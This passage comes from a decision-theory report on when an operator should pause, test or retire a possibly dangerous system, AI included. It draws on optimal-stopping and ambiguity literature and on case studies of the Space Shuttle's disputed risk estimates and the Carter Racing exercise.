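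Neither figure can exceed 28, the value of getting the same information immediately and for free. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that quasi-option value cannot exceed the value of information. He warns that some of his conclusions change when the choice is a matter of degree, as it would be for an operator that could keep the system running for a few customers.

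The option to pause can also greatly delay permanent retirement. In *Optimal Abandonment of EU Coal-fired Stations*, Abadie, Chamorro and González-Eguino (2011) calculated when the owner of a coal station should close it permanently. As Rhoden reports their results, the owner of a station with ten years left should do so at a carbon price of €45.6 a tonne if the only alternative is to run it continuously, but at €162 if the owner can also close it temporarily and wait. For a dangerous AI system, such a delay is harmless as long as the system is actually paused, but dangerous if the operator cites the option to pause as a reason not to retire the system and keeps running it.

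### When caution refuses the test

An operator who follows the maxmin rule would turn down even a perfect test if running it caused any loss. Suppose the test loses 10 units. In the worst case for pausing, the pessimist is right and the operator retires the plant after losing those 10 units. Retiring at once loses nothing, so the operator does that instead. The smooth rule gives the same answer if the operator is averse enough to ambiguity. With equal weights and exponential φ, the operator retires at once when the parameter λ from the first section exceeds about 0.07, even though pausing for the test would gain 44 units on average.

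This is a form of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objection that ambiguity aversion can make people avoid information. In *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, Epstein and Ji (2022) defend this behaviour as rational. They extend Ellsberg's experiment by letting the player pay to observe a noisy signal about the unknown urn before betting. For some players, the best choice is to learn nothing and bet on the known urn. Epstein and Ji suggest that this could explain experiments in which some people ignored a chance to learn about the unknown urn even when doing so had no visible cost.

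Epstein and Ji also study a statistician who pays for data to decide between two hypotheses and has a set of possible starting probabilities instead of one. If a Bayesian with any of those probabilities would stop collecting data, the statistician should stop too. The statistician may also be right to stop when all of those Bayesians would continue, because the statistician considers the worst case separately after each possible observation, as in the shortcut called rectangularity, and no single Bayesian is that pessimistic about all of them.

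The operator with two experts refuses the test largely because the maxmin rule treats the pessimist's estimate as certain, and someone who is certain that the system is dangerous has no use for a test. Under Yang's milder version, which takes the worst case over a range of weights, the operator usually accepts the test. If the weight on the pessimist ranges from 10 to 60 percent, pausing for a test that is right 90 percent of the time and costs 10 units is worth at least 12 units, compared with 0 for retiring and −123 in the worst case for running. The operator would refuse this test only if the range extended above 70 percent.

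## Stopping before a failure whose timing is disputed

An operator that turns down a test still learns something each month its system runs without failing, so it needs a stopping date that will still look right when it arrives. *Timing Decisions under Model Uncertainty* (Auster and Kellner, 2023) shows that a cautious decision-maker may stop earlier or later than she first planned, depending on what her experts disagree about.

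In their problem, a decision-maker gains by waiting but gets nothing if an unknown deadline passes before she acts. Their main example is a start-up that keeps improving its product while a competitor may launch first. For an operator, the deadline is the failure. Suppose a system adds 1 unit of benefit a month, and a failure would destroy everything gained so far. The operator wants to withdraw the system as late as it can, but before it fails. (The calculations about operators in this section are the author's own.)

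### The first expert to say stop

Let u(t) be the value of having stopped at month t, and S(t) the chance that the system has not failed by then. A plan to stop at t is worth S(t)u(t). Waiting slightly longer adds to the payoff at a rate of u′(t), but with a chance of h(t) per month the operator loses u(t). The best time to stop is when the two balance:

u′(t)/u(t) = h(t).

This is the earlier no-successor rule, h = b/L, with u′(t) as the monthly benefit and u(t) as the loss. Because the loss grows as benefits accumulate, even a system with a constant hazard now has a best stopping date. In the example, u(t) = t, so the operator should stop when 1/t equals the hazard rate.

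Suppose a pessimist puts the hazard at 1/10 a month and would stop at month 10, while an optimist puts it at 1/20 and would stop at month 20. An operator who follows the maxmin rule stops at month 10. Auster and Kellner prove that, under the same rule, a decision-maker whose experts disagree only about timing always stops as soon as one of them would.

The proof starts at month 10, when everyone agrees stopping is worth 10. The pessimist thinks any further wait is worth less, so the worst case for waiting is below 10. Before month 10, both experts think waiting until then is better than stopping at once.

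An operator who starts by giving the two experts equal weight and updates by Bayes' rule stops at about month 15. By then the system's survival has lowered the pessimist's weight from 50 to 32 percent, and the weighted average hazard is 6.6 percent a month, or about 1/15. If one more expert put the hazard at 1/2 a month, the maxmin operator would stop at month 2, however many other experts disagreed.

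The same result applies to an operator who is waiting for something good. Suppose it has paused a system and hopes to find a repair worth 60 units. The loss from the pause rises steadily, reaching 1 unit a month after 10 months and 2 after 20. The operator should give up when the loss from another month exceeds 60 times the monthly chance of finding the repair. An expert who puts that chance at 5 percent would give up after 30 months. One who puts it at 2 percent would give up after 12, and so would the maxmin operator.

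### A plan the operator will not keep

The pessimist in the first example expects a higher hazard than the optimist at every age. Auster and Kellner show that if one expert predicts the highest hazard at every age, the maxmin decision-maker keeps to her original plan. If no expert does, for some payoffs she will stop before the date she first chose.

Suppose one expert still puts the hazard at a constant 1/20 per month, but another expects the system to wear, with a hazard of t/144 per month after t months. The second expert's estimate is lower than the first's until month 7.2 and higher after that. By the second expert's estimate, the best time to stop is month 12, when the hazard reaches 1/12 per month.

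| Stopping date | Value at the start, constant hazard | Value at the start, wear | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 6.6 | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| Month 14.4 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Month 20 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

At the start, planning to stop at month 14.4 gives the highest worst-case value, and the two experts' values are equal there. But if the system is still running at month 12, stopping then is worth 12 for certain, while continuing to month 14.4 is worth only 11.6 according to the wear expert, so the operator stops.

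The plan always allowed for the system surviving to month 12, but the worst case now comes from a different expert. At the start, the constant-hazard expert gave the lower value for a 12-month plan because that expert saw more danger in the early months. Those months are over, so only the danger ahead matters, and the wear expert expects more of it. Economists call it dynamic inconsistency when a decision-maker chooses the best plan and later wants to abandon it, even though events have gone as the plan allowed. Judged from the start, the operator's change of mind at month 12 lowers its worst case from 7.0 to 6.6.

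### When experts also dispute the harm of withdrawal

We have assumed so far that everyone agrees about what the operator keeps if it stops in time. With an AI system, the experts may also disagree about how much damage withdrawing it would do. Customers may have rebuilt their work around the system and have no good substitute.

Suppose an engineer puts the hazard at 1/10 a month and thinks withdrawal does no harm, while an economist puts it at 1/20 and thinks withdrawal would destroy a tenth of the accumulated benefit. At the start, the maxmin operator plans to stop at month 10, as before. At month 10, stopping is worth 10 according to the engineer and 9 according to the economist, so its worst case is 9. Waiting one more month is worth 9.95 according to the engineer and 9.4 according to the economist, so its worst case is 9.4, and the operator waits. The operator keeps waiting for the same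 reason every month until month 20, when the economist would stop.

The engineer's warning does not affect these monthly decisions, because the economist's estimates are the worst case both for stopping now and for waiting a little longer. Auster and Kellner show that, in general, once the payoffs differ, the expert with the lowest estimate of the payoff from stopping determines whether a short wait looks worthwhile, even if another expert estimates a much higher hazard. The size of the difference does not matter. If the economist thought withdrawal would destroy only a thousandth of the benefit, an operator who acted only on its present preferences would still run the system until month 20.

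An operator that foresees this can protect itself by stopping before the temptation to wait becomes too strong. To find the date, it works backwards from month 20. The last earlier date at which stopping is as good as waiting until month 20 is month 17.8, where both have a worst case of about 16. But if the operator would stop at month 17.8, it must repeat the comparison with that date, and the last earlier date at which stopping is as good as waiting is month 15. No earlier date passes the same comparison with month 15, so the operator stops then. It would have preferred to stop at month 10, but at month 10 it knows that it will stop at month 15, and waiting until then has a slightly better worst case (9.1) than stopping immediately (9).

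| Share of the benefit that withdrawal destroys, according to the economist | Plan at the start | Date without foresight | Date with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | month 10 | month 10 | month 10 |
| 1% | 10 | 20 | 11 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| 30% | 10 | 20 | 20 |

As the dispute about the payoff shrinks, the date with foresight returns to month 10, and Auster and Kellner prove that it always approaches the earliest date that any expert recommends. Foresight therefore works well if the dispute about withdrawal is small. It does not help in the bottom row, because the operator never prefers stopping to waiting until month 20.

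The delay arises only because the person more worried about withdrawal is less worried about failure. If the engineer were more worried about both, the operator would keep to its plan and stop at month 10. An operator in a dispute like this should find out early how damaging withdrawal would be, perhaps by withdrawing the system from a few customers. Otherwise, a modest disagreement about that damage can double the time the operator runs a system that one of its experts considers dangerous.

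### Dropping an expert after a clean record

So far, the operator has listened to every expert until the end, however well the system did. Auster and Kellner also consider a decision-maker who drops experts whose forecasts fit the record badly. Following a rule from Epstein and Schneider (2007), she keeps an expert only if the probability that expert gave the record is at least a chosen fraction of the highest probability any expert gave it.

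For the pessimist and optimist who disagree only about timing, an operator using a fraction of 70 percent drops the pessimist after 7.1 months without a failure and then runs the system until month 20. With a fraction of 50 percent, the operator wouldn't drop the pessimist until month 13.9, so it stops the system at month 10.

A clean record of 7.1 months is poor grounds for ignoring the pessimist, because the system has a 49 percent chance of lasting that long even if the pessimist is right. The problem is worse for rare catastrophes. The operator whose experts said 1 percent and 0.01 percent a month would start ignoring the pessimist after 36 months without a failure, but the system has a 70 percent chance of lasting that long if the pessimist is right.

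Dropping experts can also make a foresighted operator stop sooner. Take the dispute between the engineer and the economist, with a tenth of the benefit at stake. If the fraction is 55 percent, the operator would drop the engineer at month 12 and then run the system until month 20. It foresees this, so it stops the system at month 12 instead of month 15. If the fraction is 80 percent, it drops the engineer before month 5, when waiting until month 20 still looks better than stopping, and it never stops early.

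### Sets of beliefs that keep a plan stable

Economists can remove the inconsistency by changing the set of beliefs. Riedel (2007), in *Optimal Stopping under Ambiguity*, explains the problem with a gamble that works like two coin flips. One expert puts the chance of heads at 1/3 on each flip, and the other puts it at 2/3. The player can stop after the first flip and take 3 for heads or 1 for tails. If she continues, she gets 6 when the two flips differ and nothing when they match.

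Both experts put the chance of two different flips at 4/9, so a plan to flip twice is worth 8/3, or about 2.67, whoever is right. But after heads, going on is worth 2 in the worst case, where the chance of tails is 1/3, so she would stop and take 3. After tails, going on is also worth 2 in the worst case, so she would flip again rather than take 1. Working backwards from these choices, and assuming the lower chance of heads on the first flip, she values the gamble at 7/3, or about 2.33. She would therefore refuse an offer of 2.5 not to play if she judged the whole plan at once, but accept it if she worked backwards.

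The two methods give different results because working backwards uses a belief that neither expert holds. Under that belief, the chance of heads is 1/3 on the first flip, and 2/3 on the second if the first was heads. The earlier studies of bus engines and fragile parts used a rectangular set of beliefs, which already contains every such combination. For any two beliefs in the set and any date, it also contains the belief that follows one up to that date and the other afterwards. Epstein and Schneider showed in 2003 that maxmin preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if the set is rectangular.

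Riedel's stopping theorem builds on this. Let X_t be the payoff from stopping at date t, and let Q be a rectangular set of beliefs. At the last date T, the value of the problem is U_T = X_T. At each earlier date it is

U_t = max{ X_t, min over P in Q of E_P[U_{t+1}, given what is known at t] }.

The decision-maker should stop the first time U_t equals X_t. Riedel also proves that the decision-maker acts like a Bayesian who holds one particular belief from the set. The published version of the theory is *Optimal Stopping With Multiple Priors* (Riedel, 2009).

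In one of Riedel's examples, a driver wants to park near a landing stage on the Rhine. The driver doesn't know how likely each space is to be free, but assumes the chance is at least 1 percent. The theorem implies that the driver should act as if the chance were exactly 1 percent for every space, and take the first free space from 68 places before the landing stage. If the true chance were 10 percent, a driver who knew it would start looking only 6 places away (calculated for this report with Riedel's formula).

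A rectangular set does not help the operator carry out the better plan of stopping at month 14.4, which has a higher worst-case value. In the dispute between wear and a constant hazard, the set must include a system with a hazard of 1/20 until month 7.2 and t/144 afterwards, which neither expert believes in. The operator then plans from the start to stop at month 12, when it would have stopped anyway.

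The extra beliefs can also lead the operator to reject advice on which all its experts agree. Suppose the operator could earn 6.5 by never deploying the system. Both experts would rather deploy it and stop at month 12, which they value at 6.6 and 7.3. The operator with the rectangular set would not deploy it, because under the combined hazard, running the system until month 12 is worth only 6.1 at the start.

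*Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity* (Huang and Yu, 2021) cites earlier work showing that the alpha-maxmin rule, which also gives some weight to the best case, can be inconsistent even with a rectangular set. This report's own variant of the coin game shows why. The chance of heads on each flip can be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3, whatever it is on the other flip, and the player gives equal weight to the worst and best cases. If the first flip is tails, she gets 2 and the game ends. If it is heads, she can take 3.2 or flip again for 6 on tails and nothing on heads.

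After heads, flipping again is worth between 2 and 4, so she values it at 3 and takes the 3.2 instead. But at the start, she values the plan to flip again after heads at 2.67 and the plan to take the 3.2 at 2.6. She values the plan to flip again more highly because in its best case the first flip is likely to be heads and the second is likely to be tails. Once the first flip has come up heads, how likely that was no longer affects her choice.

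Huang and Yu look for stopping rules that the decision-maker will actually follow, given what she will want later. Economists call this approach consistent planning and trace it to Strotz in 1955. Auster and Kellner's foresighted decision-maker also plans this way. In Huang and Yu's example of a firm deciding when to act on an investment option, greater ambiguity aversion makes the firm more eager to stop.

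### Adding experts to the panel

*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) proposes enlarging the panel of experts so that the panel's plans do not lead to regret. Under the initial decision rule, the decision-maker chooses a policy if all the experts prefer it and uses the maxmin rule if they disagree. She also knows what kind of news will arrive before the outcome.

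To enlarge the panel, she takes one expert's probabilities for the possible pieces of news. She then pairs each piece of news with any expert's revised opinion after hearing it, and can choose a different expert each time. She adds every such combination to the panel as a new expert with a veto. The enlarged panel is the smallest set that contains the original panel and is rectangular for those possible pieces of news.

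They illustrate the need for this with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which may be low, medium or high. All the experts give "low" a probability of 1/3, but have no information about how the other 2/3 divides between "medium" and "high". One policy yields 10 if sensitivity is low or high, and a second yields 10 if it is medium or high. Under the maxmin rule the government chooses the second, because it has a 2/3 probability of yielding 10 whichever expert is right. Suppose the government will soon learn whether sensitivity is high. If it is, both policies yield 10. If it is not, the worst case for the second policy is that sensitivity is certainly low, so the government would prefer the first. It can therefore foresee that the news will either make it regret its choice or leave it indifferent. The enlarged panel chooses the first policy from the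 beginning.

But Bastianello and colleagues also give an example in which enlarging the panel reverses a choice that every original expert supported. One policy yields 10 only if sensitivity is low, and the other yields 10 only if it is medium or high. Every original expert prefers the second policy, giving it a 2/3 chance of success. The enlarged panel includes one expert who is certain that sensitivity is low and another who gives "low" a chance of only 1/9. The second policy's worst-case expected payoff is now zero, while the first's is above zero, so the government chooses the first.

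They accept this reversal as reflecting the greater ambiguity that the news creates. That is hard to defend if the panel is meant to inform the operator. The original experts agreed that "low" had a probability of exactly 1/3, and nobody has found evidence against it. The additional experts are there only to stop the government from changing its mind. Bastianello and colleagues quote a different view, held by Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, who think dynamic consistency is compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity does not affect. On that view, a decision-maker may reasonably prefer one policy today and another after the news.

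An enlarged panel may still help an operator check whether the decision would change if one expert were right about the early months and another about the later ones. If a real expert finds that combination plausible, it belongs in the set. Otherwise, the operator has no reason to let it override what the actual experts recommend.

### Whether to fix the date in advance

The operator could instead keep its original experts and bind itself to its initial plan, as the method for the coal plant assumed the plant's owner would.

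In the dispute between wear and a constant hazard, a binding date of month 14.4 would raise the worst case, as calculated at the start, from 6.6 to 7.0. But at month 12 the operator would have to keep running a system that the wear expert wants to withdraw. If that expert is right, the system has a 20 percent chance of failing in the next 2.4 months. The reason for running it longer was the danger of the early months, and few people would accept that as a reason to continue once the system has survived them.

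The case for commitment is much stronger in the dispute about withdrawal. In the example where the economist thinks a tenth of the benefit is at stake, the plan to stop at month 10 has a worst-case value of 3.7, judged at the start. The worst-case value is 3.3 for stopping at month 15, which is the best the operator can do with foresight alone, and 2.7 for running the system until month 20. A binding date prevents the operator from changing its mind and keeping the disputed system running for longer.

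An operator can get most of the benefit by fixing a latest stopping date while staying free to stop earlier. In the wear example, this gives up the small gain from waiting until month 14.4. In the withdrawal example, a latest date of month 10 gives the operator the full value of its original plan. If a failure would do damage beyond destroying past benefits, running too long becomes worse relative to stopping too soon, which strengthens the case for fixing only the latest date.

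Such a rule should still let the operator extend the deadline if a test result changes an expert's estimate. Reaching the deadline without a failure does not justify an extension, because the operator allowed for that possibility when it chose the date. The operator could decide at the start which results would justify an extension and how long it would be, so that later managers could not treat another month without a failure as new information.

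An operator who averages its experts' views and updates by Bayes' rule does not need to bind itself in advance to a stopping date. If it starts with equal weights on the pessimist and the optimist, it plans to stop at about month 15, and when that month arrives it still wants to stop. This is an advantage over the maxmin rule, but only for an operator who can defend the weights.

A promise to stop is also unreliable if the people who made it can cancel it. At month 10, the maxmin operator in the withdrawal dispute prefers to wait, and its board would vote for an extension for the same reason. Someone else must therefore have the power to enforce the date, such as a regulator whose permission to run the system expires at month 10.

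## The Space Shuttle, at 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000

Between 1981 and 2011, NASA launched the Space Shuttle 135 times and lost two of the vehicles with everyone aboard. Until the first loss, people inside the programme disagreed a thousandfold about how likely such a loss was. NASA itself decided whether each flight met its safety criteria. (Calculations in this section without a named source are the author's own.)

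The first loss came on January 28, 1986, when Challenger broke up on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In his own appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 per flight to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the high figures and managers the low ones. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one.

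### Where the two figures came from

The higher estimate, 1 in 100, was supported by the record of earlier rockets. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, reviewed nearly 2,900 earlier flights and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Some of those flights used new rockets whose design errors had not yet been found, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for a mature rocket. He thought special care with parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but doubted that 1 in 1,000 was achievable with the technology of the time. The Shuttle had two solid rocket boosters, which doubled the risk per flight.

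The managers had no comparable calculation. In a 1985 safety analysis for missions carrying a plutonium power supply, NASA officials pointed out that the failure rates came from unmanned rockets. They wrote that the probability of success for a manned vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials also said that manned programmes relied on engineering judgment rather than numerical probabilities. That is a weak defence, because the engineers judged the risk to be a thousand times higher than the managers did.

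The engineers also disagreed with each other. Rocketdyne, which built the main engines, estimated the chance of a failure caused by them at 1 in 10,000, while NASA's engineers at the Marshall center estimated 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable, and management claimed 1 in 100,000. If the four estimates are weighted equally and the consultant's is taken as 1.5 in 100, a linear pool gives 1 in 217 and a geometric pool gives about 1 in 2,100.

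Feynman made a rough check using the engines' record of about 250,000 seconds of running and perhaps 16 serious failures, only three of them in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, or 500 flights for one engine, which makes the risk 1 in 500 per engine per flight. A Shuttle could survive some engine failures, but it also had three engines, so he would not put the risk to the mission below 1 in 500. The geometric pool is well below 1 in 500.

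Feynman offered two explanations for the gap between managers' and engineers' estimates. Managers may have wanted to convince the government of NASA's perfection so that it would keep funding the agency, or they may have sincerely believed their figure because they hardly communicated with their own engineers. NASA made a similar claim to the public when the first Shuttle flew in April 1981, assuring Americans that it was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

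NASA had also long avoided calculating such risks. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, an analysis for the Apollo programme had put the chance of success below 5 percent, which strengthened NASA's preference for seeking reliability through design. After Challenger, the National Research Council found that NASA relied too much on qualitative assessments, as GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, later reported. Unlike the operator in the first section, who had two equally qualified experts, NASA had one estimate based on experience and another that seems to have been closer to a target.

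### One launch and 135 launches

The engineers gave a single launch a 99 percent chance of success and the managers gave it 99.999 percent, so a loss would have surprised both. But their estimates lead to very different forecasts for the whole programme.

| | At 1 in 100 | At 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss on one launch | 1% | 0.001% |
| Chance of at least one loss in 25 launches | 22% | 0.025% |
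| Chance of at least one loss in 135 launches | 74% | 0.13% |
| Chance of two or more losses in 135 launches | 39% | about one in a million |

A manager may reasonably accept a 1 percent risk of losing the crew on the next launch, but if NASA accepts that risk on 135 flights, it will probably lose a crew. If NASA can resume flying after each loss, accepting the risk of each launch is consistent with accepting the risk of the whole programme. But if the first loss ends the programme, then at the engineers' figure it would make on average only 74 of its 135 flights, including the one that failed.

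### What 25 flights could show

By January 1986, the Shuttle had flown safely 24 times. The chance of that was 79 percent if the engineers were right and almost 100 percent if the managers were, so the evidence favoured the managers by only about 1.3 to 1. Someone who had started with equal confidence in both would have put the chance that the managers were right at 56 percent. NASA would have needed about 300 safe flights in a row to reach odds of 20 to 1 in the managers' favour from safe flights alone. At the rate it was flying, that would have taken nearly 60 years.

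The loss of the 25th flight was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' figure as under the managers'. Including the 24 earlier flights, the record favoured the engineers' figure by nearly 800 to 1. Someone who was initially 99.9 percent sure of the managers' figure would still have thought it slightly more likely than the engineers'. After Columbia was lost on the 113th flight, the record favoured the engineers' figure by more than 300,000 to 1, enough to overcome almost any initial confidence in the managers.

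The record was much less useful for judging whether the engineers were right. *Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how NASA later used its latest risk model and what it had learned from 30 years of flights to recalculate the risk of losing the crew and vehicle at milestones from the first flight onwards. The Shuttle programme's safety office in Houston did the work, according to collectSPACE. The newspaper Florida Today, quoted in Westgard's *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (2011), reported that the risk was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, including Challenger's last, and had fallen to about 1 in 90 by the end of the programme.

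If those estimates are right, NASA had only a 7 percent chance of completing the first 24 flights safely. Yet 24 successes and then a loss is about as likely under them (0.71 percent) as under a constant risk of 1 in 100 (0.79 percent). So although the accident discredited the managers' figure, nobody could tell from the flight record that the engineers' figure was also too low, perhaps by a factor of ten.

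### When a warning counts as a safety margin

NASA could have learned that the managers were wrong before it lost a Shuttle. Feynman argued that if the risk was not tiny, flights would show troubles and near failures, and they did. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints, in one case through a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The bridge has no safety factor, because its designers had not allowed for any crack.

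As in the earlier example of near-misses, the erosion could have settled the dispute only if both sides had agreed on what it meant. If both had accepted that 20 flights have serious erosion for every one that is lost, a single flight with serious erosion would have favoured the engineers' estimate over the managers' by 1,000 to 1, as a loss would. Without that agreement, the managers could keep their figure by deciding that erosion was common and harmless. An operator that wants to learn from near-misses should therefore write down, before any occur, what each kind would imply about the failure rate.

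NASA also loosened its rules for when to stop using a part. Originally, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice as long as the time NASA wanted to certify, and NASA later applied this test to separate components. Then cracks appeared in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit. The last inspection without cracks was at 1,100 seconds, so the cracks might have started well before the limit. About two-thirds of the blade sets that ran past the limit had cracks. NASA argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, and none had broken. Feynman noticed that such changes often came with apparently logical arguments.

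NASA was much stricter with the Shuttle's flight software. An independent group tested each release as a fault-finding customer would. Everyone treated an error at that stage as very serious, and only about six had turned up. Feynman thought this system was of the highest quality, but managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the Shuttle's history.

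### Two groundings and a retirement

After Challenger, NASA grounded the fleet for 32 months, until September 1988, and redesigned the booster joint and other risky parts. It also built a new orbiter, Endeavour, to replace the lost one, but a new orbiter would have been no safer on the old boosters, because the flaw was in the boosters' design.

The Los Angeles Times reported that by 1996 NASA managers acknowledged another disaster was a realistic possibility. Columbia broke up during re-entry on February 1, 2003, and NASA grounded the fleet again until July 2005. By then NASA roughly estimated the risk at 1 in 100, The New York Times (2005) reported, although it had lost 2 shuttles in 113 flights, or 1 in 57. A spokesman said the estimate had risen because NASA understood the craft better. Official estimates had climbed from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100, while the real risk, if the later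 study is right, had been falling from 1 in 10 towards the same figure.

The board that investigated the Columbia accident said that NASA should recertify the Shuttle, from its materials up to the complete system, before flying it beyond 2010. This requirement resembles the latest stopping date in the previous section, which an operator could extend only if new evidence justified it. More safe flights would not have met the board's condition. In 2004 the government decided to retire the Shuttle after it finished assembling the International Space Station, which was then expected by 2010. NASA flew the last three missions in 2011, ending in July.

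NASA retired the Shuttle when it was about ten times safer than on its first flights. That may still have been the right time, because an operator has to weigh the risk against the benefit, and a flight was worth less once the space station was complete. Ten more flights, each with a 1 in 90 chance of losing the Shuttle, would have carried an 11 percent chance of a third loss.

### What the decision rules would have advised

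Whether a rule would have approved these launches depends on how bad a loss is compared with the benefit of a successful flight. The table shows the largest loss, as a multiple of that benefit, at which each rule would still approve a launch. The calculations for the expected-value and smooth rules weight the engineers' and managers' estimates equally in 1981, then update the weights by Bayes' rule. The smooth rule again uses φ(x) = −exp(−x).

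| Date | Weight on the engineers | Expected value | Smooth | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1981, first flight | 50% | 200 | 149 | 100 |
| January 1986, after 24 safe flights | 44% | 227 | 159 | 100 |
| After Challenger, before any repair | 99.9% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| July 2005, one estimate of 1 in 100 | – | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2011, one estimate of 1 in 90 | – | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The 24 safe flights made the expected-value operator and the smooth operator more willing to launch the 25th, which failed. After Challenger, all three rules give the same answer, because too little disagreement remained for an aversion to it to change the decision.

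IEEE Spectrum puts the value of the lost vehicle at $3 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that each flight was worth $100 million more than it cost. The vehicle was then worth 30 flights, and about 14 more were lost during the 32 months on the ground. Adding something for the loss of the crew might bring the total to 50 flights. Following any rule in the table would then have meant launching on every date, whether the rule relied on the engineers or the managers.

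But the dispute still mattered for deciding how long to pause for repairs. A perfect repair in 1986 would have protected the 110 flights that followed. That would have been worth grounding the fleet for up to ten years if the engineers' figure was right, but only about four days if the managers' was. The dispute also mattered to the people on board. Feynman thought the most serious effect of the managers' figure was to encourage ordinary citizens to fly as if the Shuttle were as safe as an airliner.

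If the early risk was 1 in 10, each of those launches lost an average of 4 flights' worth of benefit, and none of the rules would have stopped them. The maxmin rule protects an operator only against risks up to the worst estimate on its panel, and here even the pessimists seem to have underestimated the risk.

### A racing team with the same problem

Business schools teach the Challenger decision through a case called Carter Racing, in which a team must decide whether to enter a race on a cold morning. Players learn only afterwards that the facts mirror the Shuttle launch, as a former student recalls in the forum thread *Carter Racing Exercise?*. Borgonovo and Marinacci (2015), in *Decision analysis under ambiguity*, use the case to compare expected utility, the smooth model and maxmin. They work out how to evaluate a decision tree with several uncertain events under each rule, and when the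 rules lead to equivalent problems. They also split the premium a cautious decision-maker would pay into parts due to risk aversion and ambiguity aversion, which helps show whether caution is being counted twice.

*Speed Ventures* (Brittain and Sitkin, 2021) updates the case and includes enough figures for a simple comparison. In it, a racing team's engine has failed in 7 of 24 races. Pat, the engine mechanic, suspects that cold weather damages the head gasket. Robin, the chief mechanic, sees no connection, because the failures happened across the whole range of temperatures from 53 to 82°F. It is now 40°F, and the team has an hour to decide whether to race.

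The tree below includes the season's debts, a $500,000 oil contract that the team loses if the engine fails on television, and one year of a $1 million tyre sponsorship that it wins by finishing in the top five. It leaves out the prize money, which the case does not specify.

| Choice and result | Team's position |
|---|---|
| Withdraw | $457,500 |
| Race and finish in the top five | $1,475,000 |
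| Race and do worse, without an engine failure | $475,000 |
| Race and lose the engine | −$45,000 |

In the 17 races without an engine failure, the team finished in the top five 12 times. If that rate holds, racing is better than withdrawing as long as the chance of engine failure is below 59 percent. Robin's view implies a 29 percent chance, which makes racing worth $366,000 more than withdrawing. Pat admits to being unsure and gives no number, but if Pat's theory means a 95 percent chance of failure at 40°F, racing is worth $441,000 less than withdrawing.

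Suppose the team gives Pat's theory a weight of one third. Under expected value, racing is worth $97,000 more than withdrawing, so the team races. Under the same smooth rule as before, with money in units of $500,000, racing is worth $59,000 less than withdrawing, so the team withdraws. It also withdraws under maxmin. The team stops racing once the weight on Pat's theory reaches 45 percent under expected value, or 27 percent under the smooth rule.

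The best use of the remaining hour, which all three calculations leave out, is to find out how warm it was in the 17 races without a gasket failure. Robin's argument uses only the seven failures. If every cold race ended in a failure and most warm ones did not, Pat is probably right, even though some warm races failed too. The Shuttle flights followed that pattern. The Rogers Commission reported heat damage to seals on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If the missing temperatures would show for certain who is right, they would be worth about $147,000 to the team that decides by expected value.

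Pat also mentions a new way of seating the gasket, which has worked for two races. At the old failure rate, two good races would happen half the time, so this is very little evidence that the problem has gone away.

### How sure the managers needed to be

The managers' figure can also be tested without any flights at all. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that when an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result is really the probability given that the expert's argument is sound. The theory might be wrong, or the model, or the arithmetic. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability an operator needs is

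P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

When the calculated probability is tiny, the second term can easily be larger. For this reason, Ord and colleagues conclude that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, poses greater risks than officially estimated.

For the Shuttle, suppose that if the managers' reasoning was wrong, the risk was 1 in 50, which is Feynman's figure of 1 in 100 for a carefully built rocket, doubled because there were two boosters. If the chance of a mistake in the reasoning was 10 percent, the risk per flight was

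0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 0.002,

or about 1 in 500. That is 200 times the managers' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. To keep the total below 2 in 100,000, the managers would have had to be about 99.95 percent sure of their reasoning. A 10 percent chance of error seems generous for an estimate with no calculation behind it.

The same correction raises the engineers' figure only slightly, from 1 percent to 1.1 percent. It therefore reduces the disagreement from a factor of 1,000 to about 5 without any new data.

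The method's weakness is that someone has to choose the probability of catastrophe if the argument is wrong. For the Shuttle, Ullian's 2,900 rocket flights provided a reasonable basis for that choice. For a technology with no comparable record, an alarmist can choose a high number and an optimist a low one, so they still disagree after applying the correction. The correction also has little effect on a low estimate based on counting, such as an airliner's accident rate over millions of flights, because that estimate does not depend on a theory of why the aircraft is safe.

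Even with this weakness, the correction would have changed what NASA's managers should have done about the O-rings. A perfect repair justified a delay of four days at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, but about two years at the corrected rate of 1 in 500, with the same value placed on a loss.

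## Nuclear reactors, and what replaces them

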